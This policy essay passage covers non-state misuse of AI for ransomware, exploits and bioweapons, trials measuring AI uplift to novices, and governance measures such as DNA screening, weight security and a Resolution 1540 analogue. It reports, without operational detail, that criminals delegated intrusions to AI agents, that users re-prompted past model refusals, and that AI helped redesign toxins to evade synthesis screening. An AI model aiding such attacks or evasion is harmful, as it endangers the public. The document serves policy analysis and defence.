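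## Keeping dangerous capabilities from groups that are not states

Members can offer an outside government benefits, restrict its trade or threaten its data centres. None of this works on a ransomware gang or a terrorist cell, which does not sign international agreements, has no exports to lose and may be impossible to find. The threat of retaliation can deter a government from attacking another country, but such groups are hard to deter because a gang can disband and reappear under another name, and some terrorists already expect to die.

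Non-state groups need only a copy of a model that someone else has trained, so governments have to work mainly through the companies that supply models, computing power and laboratory materials. Bessent's protocol of May 2026 was meant to keep the strongest models from these groups. There is now some evidence of how they use the models they can get.

### Criminal use of AI in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's Claude to steal personal data and extort the victims. Anthropic counted at least 17 targets, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies (The Hacker News, 2025). The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic warned that one user could now do the work of a criminal team (The Japan Times, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a person with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware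 that AI had written.

In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believed AI had helped develop the exploit. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls this the first such case the company has identified. Several well-known criminal groups had worked together on the exploit, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). They planned a mass attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented by finding the flaw first. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them.

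By the autumn, criminals were letting AI agents do much of the work inside victims' networks. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that gave agents stolen passwords and let them work towards administrator rights. In September another ransomware gang encrypted 37 machines at a group of British schools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026), the security company Bitdefender concluded that a person had chosen the goals while an AI model handled the mechanical steps. Bitdefender inferred this partly because complete rewrites of a failed command arrived as quickly as small corrections, which would be unusual for a person typing.

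One operator can also run several campaigns at once. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Acronis into a person who connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools. This person's activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico.

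In most of these cases, AI let criminals carry out familiar attacks faster and with fewer people. Only the Google case involved finding a new flaw. It's harder to say how common such attacks are. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) depends on reports from victims, who rarely see an attacker's tools. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or run closed models. Misuse of open-weight models is probably undercounted, because their developers cannot monitor it.

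*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a RAND study commissioned by AISI, found much smaller effects in a controlled experiment. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with access to AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

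The experiment and the criminal cases are compatible. The experiment's participants used models from 2025 and mostly asked for help with work they could not do, while the criminals already knew how to run an attack and delegated parts of it to AI agents. AI may therefore help existing criminals carry out more attacks before it enables many novices to do so.

State-backed campaigns are a separate problem, even when the hackers use the same models as non-state groups. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), for example, covers North Korean IT workers who used AI to get jobs under false identities. Other governments can respond to North Korea with sanctions, and could raise a similar scheme with a friendlier government directly. State-backed and non-state attackers are sometimes hard to tell apart. Acronis presents its case as cybercrime, but an intelligence service might also be interested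 in Taiwan's government systems.

There is much less evidence on terrorists. Police said the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. American investigators said a suspect in the bombing of a California fertility clinic that May had asked another AI chat program similar questions. Both attacks used conventional explosives. No terrorist group is publicly known to have made a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help.

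### What the biology trial found

Biological weapons cause the most concern because one successful attack could kill far more people than any ransomware attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with minimal experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

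Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Both groups had to work out for themselves which methods and materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

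The trial could not settle this because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Surveyed experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

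Unlike the trial's participants, a terrorist would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, combine the separate tasks into one project, and produce and spread something far more dangerous than the practice virus. But a terrorist group might include a trained biologist. No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps such a person, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start designing one now.

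### Whether later models would help more

People offered two explanations for the null result. Laboratory work may depend on practical skill that text cannot teach, in which case better models would change little. Alternatively, the models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the second explanation by rereading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task whose first step, choosing the right materials and method, can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 began their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

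That is a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage. If better advice had brought all 60 people who requested materials to that stage, and they had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who overcame bad advice may also have been the most capable in the laboratory, and it covers only one task. But it suggests that bad advice was a good part of the barrier, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

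Tests on computers have shown larger effects for some time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice asking the questions. On one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A model that needs less skilful questioning would therefore help novices more, even without any new knowledge.

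Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans for a biological attack when they had AI, and 0.37 when they had only the internet. It found that none of the plans was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents that do biological design work on their own let experts test far more designs and make this work possible for people who could not do it before.

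No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is publicly known. GovAI's essay on the trial suggests running one about every six months, but even that might be too slow to guide decisions about open-weight releases. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so by the time results showing a large effect were published, an equally capable model might already be free to download. Governments would have to decide on safeguards before they had the results.

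### What governments could agree to do

The table lists six measures that the United States and China could adopt together and then offer to other countries. All but two lose much of their value when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

| Measure | What it blocks | What remains once a dangerous model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards and tests before release | Misuse through a company's service, and publication of the model | Nothing for that model, though tests can still stop the next one |
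| Protection of weights against theft | Copying of models that developers have withheld | Nothing for that model |
| Identity checks on large compute customers | Anonymous training or large-scale use on rented chips | Checks on large users, but not on people with their own machines |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Purchase of dangerous genetic material | Almost all of its value |
| Shared reports on misusers | Moving to another company after a ban | Evidence from police and victims, but little from developers |
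| A channel to clarify who is behind an attack | Retaliation against the wrong country | All of its value |

Existing safeguards slow people down more than they stop them. Half of the RAND participants with access to AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. In Zhang's study, by contrast, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. Some models are also easier to misuse than others. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which China's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Shared safeguards would reduce the opportunity for the safety arbitrage that Chan describes.

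Both countries already have pre-release arrangements to build on. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). But neither arrangement requires all of a country's developers to withhold a model that fails testing.

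**Theft.** A criminal group is easier to keep out than an intelligence service. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five levels of security for developers. The third should stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees, while the fifth should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. Governments could make the third level compulsory for every model above an agreed capability threshold without waiting for developers to achieve the fifth. They should also tell one another about thefts immediately, since a thief who publishes a model makes it available everywhere. GCSP notes that California already requires developers to report stolen weights. If criminals began using a capability that no published model had, that would suggest someone had stolen a model or got around a closed model's safeguards.

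**Compute customers.** Identity checks would make it harder to train a model, or run thousands of copies of one, under a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Checks limited to large customers would miss someone who rents eight H100 chips for a week. At the speed assumed earlier for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, that customer would get about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. That is too little to train a frontier model but more than enough to use or adapt a published one. If governments lowered the limit to catch such customers, cloud companies would have to investigate many students and small businesses.

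**DNA synthesis.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, since a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

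When screening is voluntary, a customer whom one company refuses can go to another. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so an agreement would have to cover the machines' makers. AI makes screening harder. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert in tests of evading such screening. Governments would therefore need to require regular updates as well as screening. In the collection that Chan opens, O'Hanlon also suggests screening the people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools.

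Chan proposes that the United States and China share what they learn about people who try to misuse AI, including what they asked for, how they behaved and what they probably intended. A developer could then recognise a method already tried elsewhere. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

Sharing names is riskier than sharing methods. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious harm. A detector that catches 99 of them and flags one innocent user in a thousand would also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Someone would have to investigate before any name was sent abroad. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist, and either might use the system to pursue dissidents. They could begin by sharing technical patterns and leave names to existing police channels, where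 a country can refuse a request.

**Clarifying who attacked.** The United States and China could use the incident channel of September 2026 to clarify who was behind an attack, if both governments agreed to use it that way. The operator whom Acronis investigated coordinated attacks through WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. If a similar attack disabled Taiwan's emergency services during a military crisis, Taipei and Washington might suspect Beijing. China could use the channel to deny responsibility, but a guilty government would do the same. China's denial would be more convincing if it shared technical evidence, shut down the servers or arrested the operator.

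### Resolution 1540 as a model

The UN Security Council has already made every government responsible for keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that never signed the treaties on these weapons.

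Governments have three main duties. They must not support a non-state actor that is trying to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. They must adopt and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using such weapons, or from helping or financing others who do. They must also control the materials involved by tracking and guarding them and by policing borders and exports.

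A committee of all 15 Security Council members oversees the resolution, with help from a small group of experts. The resolution asked each government to report within six months on what it had done. Two years later about a third had not reported, but more than 180 of the UN's 193 members now have. The experts record each country's laws in a detailed table, and the committee passes requests for help to governments and organisations that might provide it.

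The reports are much better evidence of whether a law exists than of whether anyone enforces it. Many countries have adopted laws since 2004, though controls on biological materials are generally weaker than those on nuclear ones. The committee does not investigate violations or impose sanctions. The Security Council could punish a government that ignored its duties, but any of the five permanent members could veto the punishment. It is also hard to tell whether the resolution has prevented an attack, because so few groups have seriously tried to build such weapons.

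Some governments, including India's, objected in 2004 that a council of 15 countries was making law for everyone. An AI resolution would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form, because far more countries want an AI industry than want chemical weapons. The method still has some appeal for Washington, because the United States proposed it in 2003 and it leaves enforcement to national governments, which avoids the centralised control that the Trump administration rejects. China also voted for the 2004 resolution and would have a veto over a new one.

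An AI version would have to define the following:

- **Who may not have the capability.** Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. Private companies own most frontier models, so an AI resolution could not simply ban private possession. It would have to say which companies, universities and security researchers governments may authorise, and on what conditions.
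- **What they may not have.** A nerve agent has a chemical formula. A dangerous capability depends on a test score, and the level that matters changes as defences improve. The resolution could refer to a technical list, but it would need to say who revises the list.
- **What counts as giving it to them.** A developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone, including people it would never knowingly help. A rule against intentional assistance would not cover this, so the resolution would have to say whether publishing is itself a forbidden transfer.
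- **What a government must do.** "Appropriate effective" laws, the phrase in Resolution 1540, could mean almost anything for AI. A government could comply more clearly if the resolution required particular measures, such as screening DNA orders and reporting stolen weights within 72 hours.
- **What happens to existing copies.** Making possession of a published model a crime would turn thousands of ordinary users into criminals, so the resolution would probably have to apply only to new models and to harmful use of old ones.

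The third definition would be the hardest to agree on, since both the United States and China support open-weight models. It would be easier for them to start with DNA screening. Resolution 1540 already requires governments to outlaw private work on biological weapons, with or without AI, and its committee could ask them to include DNA screening in their next reports. That would need the agreement of the committee's 15 members but not a new resolution. It would be a good sign if a growing number of governments reported inspecting DNA companies or prosecuting illegal sales. If they reported only that they had passed laws, the system would have the same weakness as the original, with no evidence that the laws were enforced.

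### Defence when denial fails

Some researchers think governments should put more effort into surviving misuse than into preventing access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits on the spread of AI are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile when a capability does get out. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that year that governments should use the time before a capability becomes widely available to adapt. This approach has clear advantages in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, including those with models nobody knew about.

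One way to use that time is to give defenders access to a new model before the public gets it. Bessent said in May 2026 that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair weaknesses that Mythos had exposed, and would then move on to regional and community banks, according to AsiaOne. This order makes sense for the financial system as a whole, but it leaves the banks with the fewest specialists until last. An international agreement would face the same problem on a larger scale, because hospitals and power companies in poor countries may have nobody who can use the model. Members could have a central team search for flaws in widely used software and send out repairs, which would help countries that never get access to the model.

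Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security reports that in one campaign a working public exploit appeared the day after the software's maker released a patch, and that attackers adapted it to break into servers. Early access does little for an organisation that installs patches a month late. Suppose 100,000 servers have a flaw, and every ten days half of those still unpatched get the patch. After a month, 12,500 would still be exposed. If half got it every two days instead, only about three would still be exposed. Automatic updates would therefore do more for many organisations than a better model for finding flaws.

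In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). People who doubt that defence can keep pace can point to these attacks, but five cases are too few for a success rate, and officials are more likely to hear about an attack that does damage than one that fails. The doubters' stronger argument is that an attacker can try many systems and needs only one to be weak, so defenders have to protect every important one.

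Defence is much slower in biology. British regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccines, wants to reduce this to 100 days. If infections doubled every five days, ten cases would become about ten million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection slowed the doubling time to ten days, ten cases would become about ten thousand. Real outbreaks don't grow so steadily, but the calculation shows why preparation that works against any disease is so valuable, since it starts working before anyone has identified the pathogen.

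Governments have not prepared as if they had chosen resilience over denial. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has cut some US biodefence funding and left important posts empty. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about biological weapons because they are so destructive and hard to defend against. The experts it cites still think an attack would take considerable expertise, which makes DNA screening and other controls on materials worth having even if models keep improving.

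The case for relying mainly on resilience is therefore good for cyberattacks and poor for biological weapons. Even in cybersecurity, defenders benefit from a delay before attackers get the same tools, so a release rule and a repair programme support each other. An agreement could combine the two by letting a developer publish a model with strong cyber capabilities once the makers of the most important software have fixed the flaws the model can find and users have had time to install the fixes. A similar condition for biological capabilities would depend on vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring that most countries do not have, so developers might have to withhold models with these capabilities for many years.
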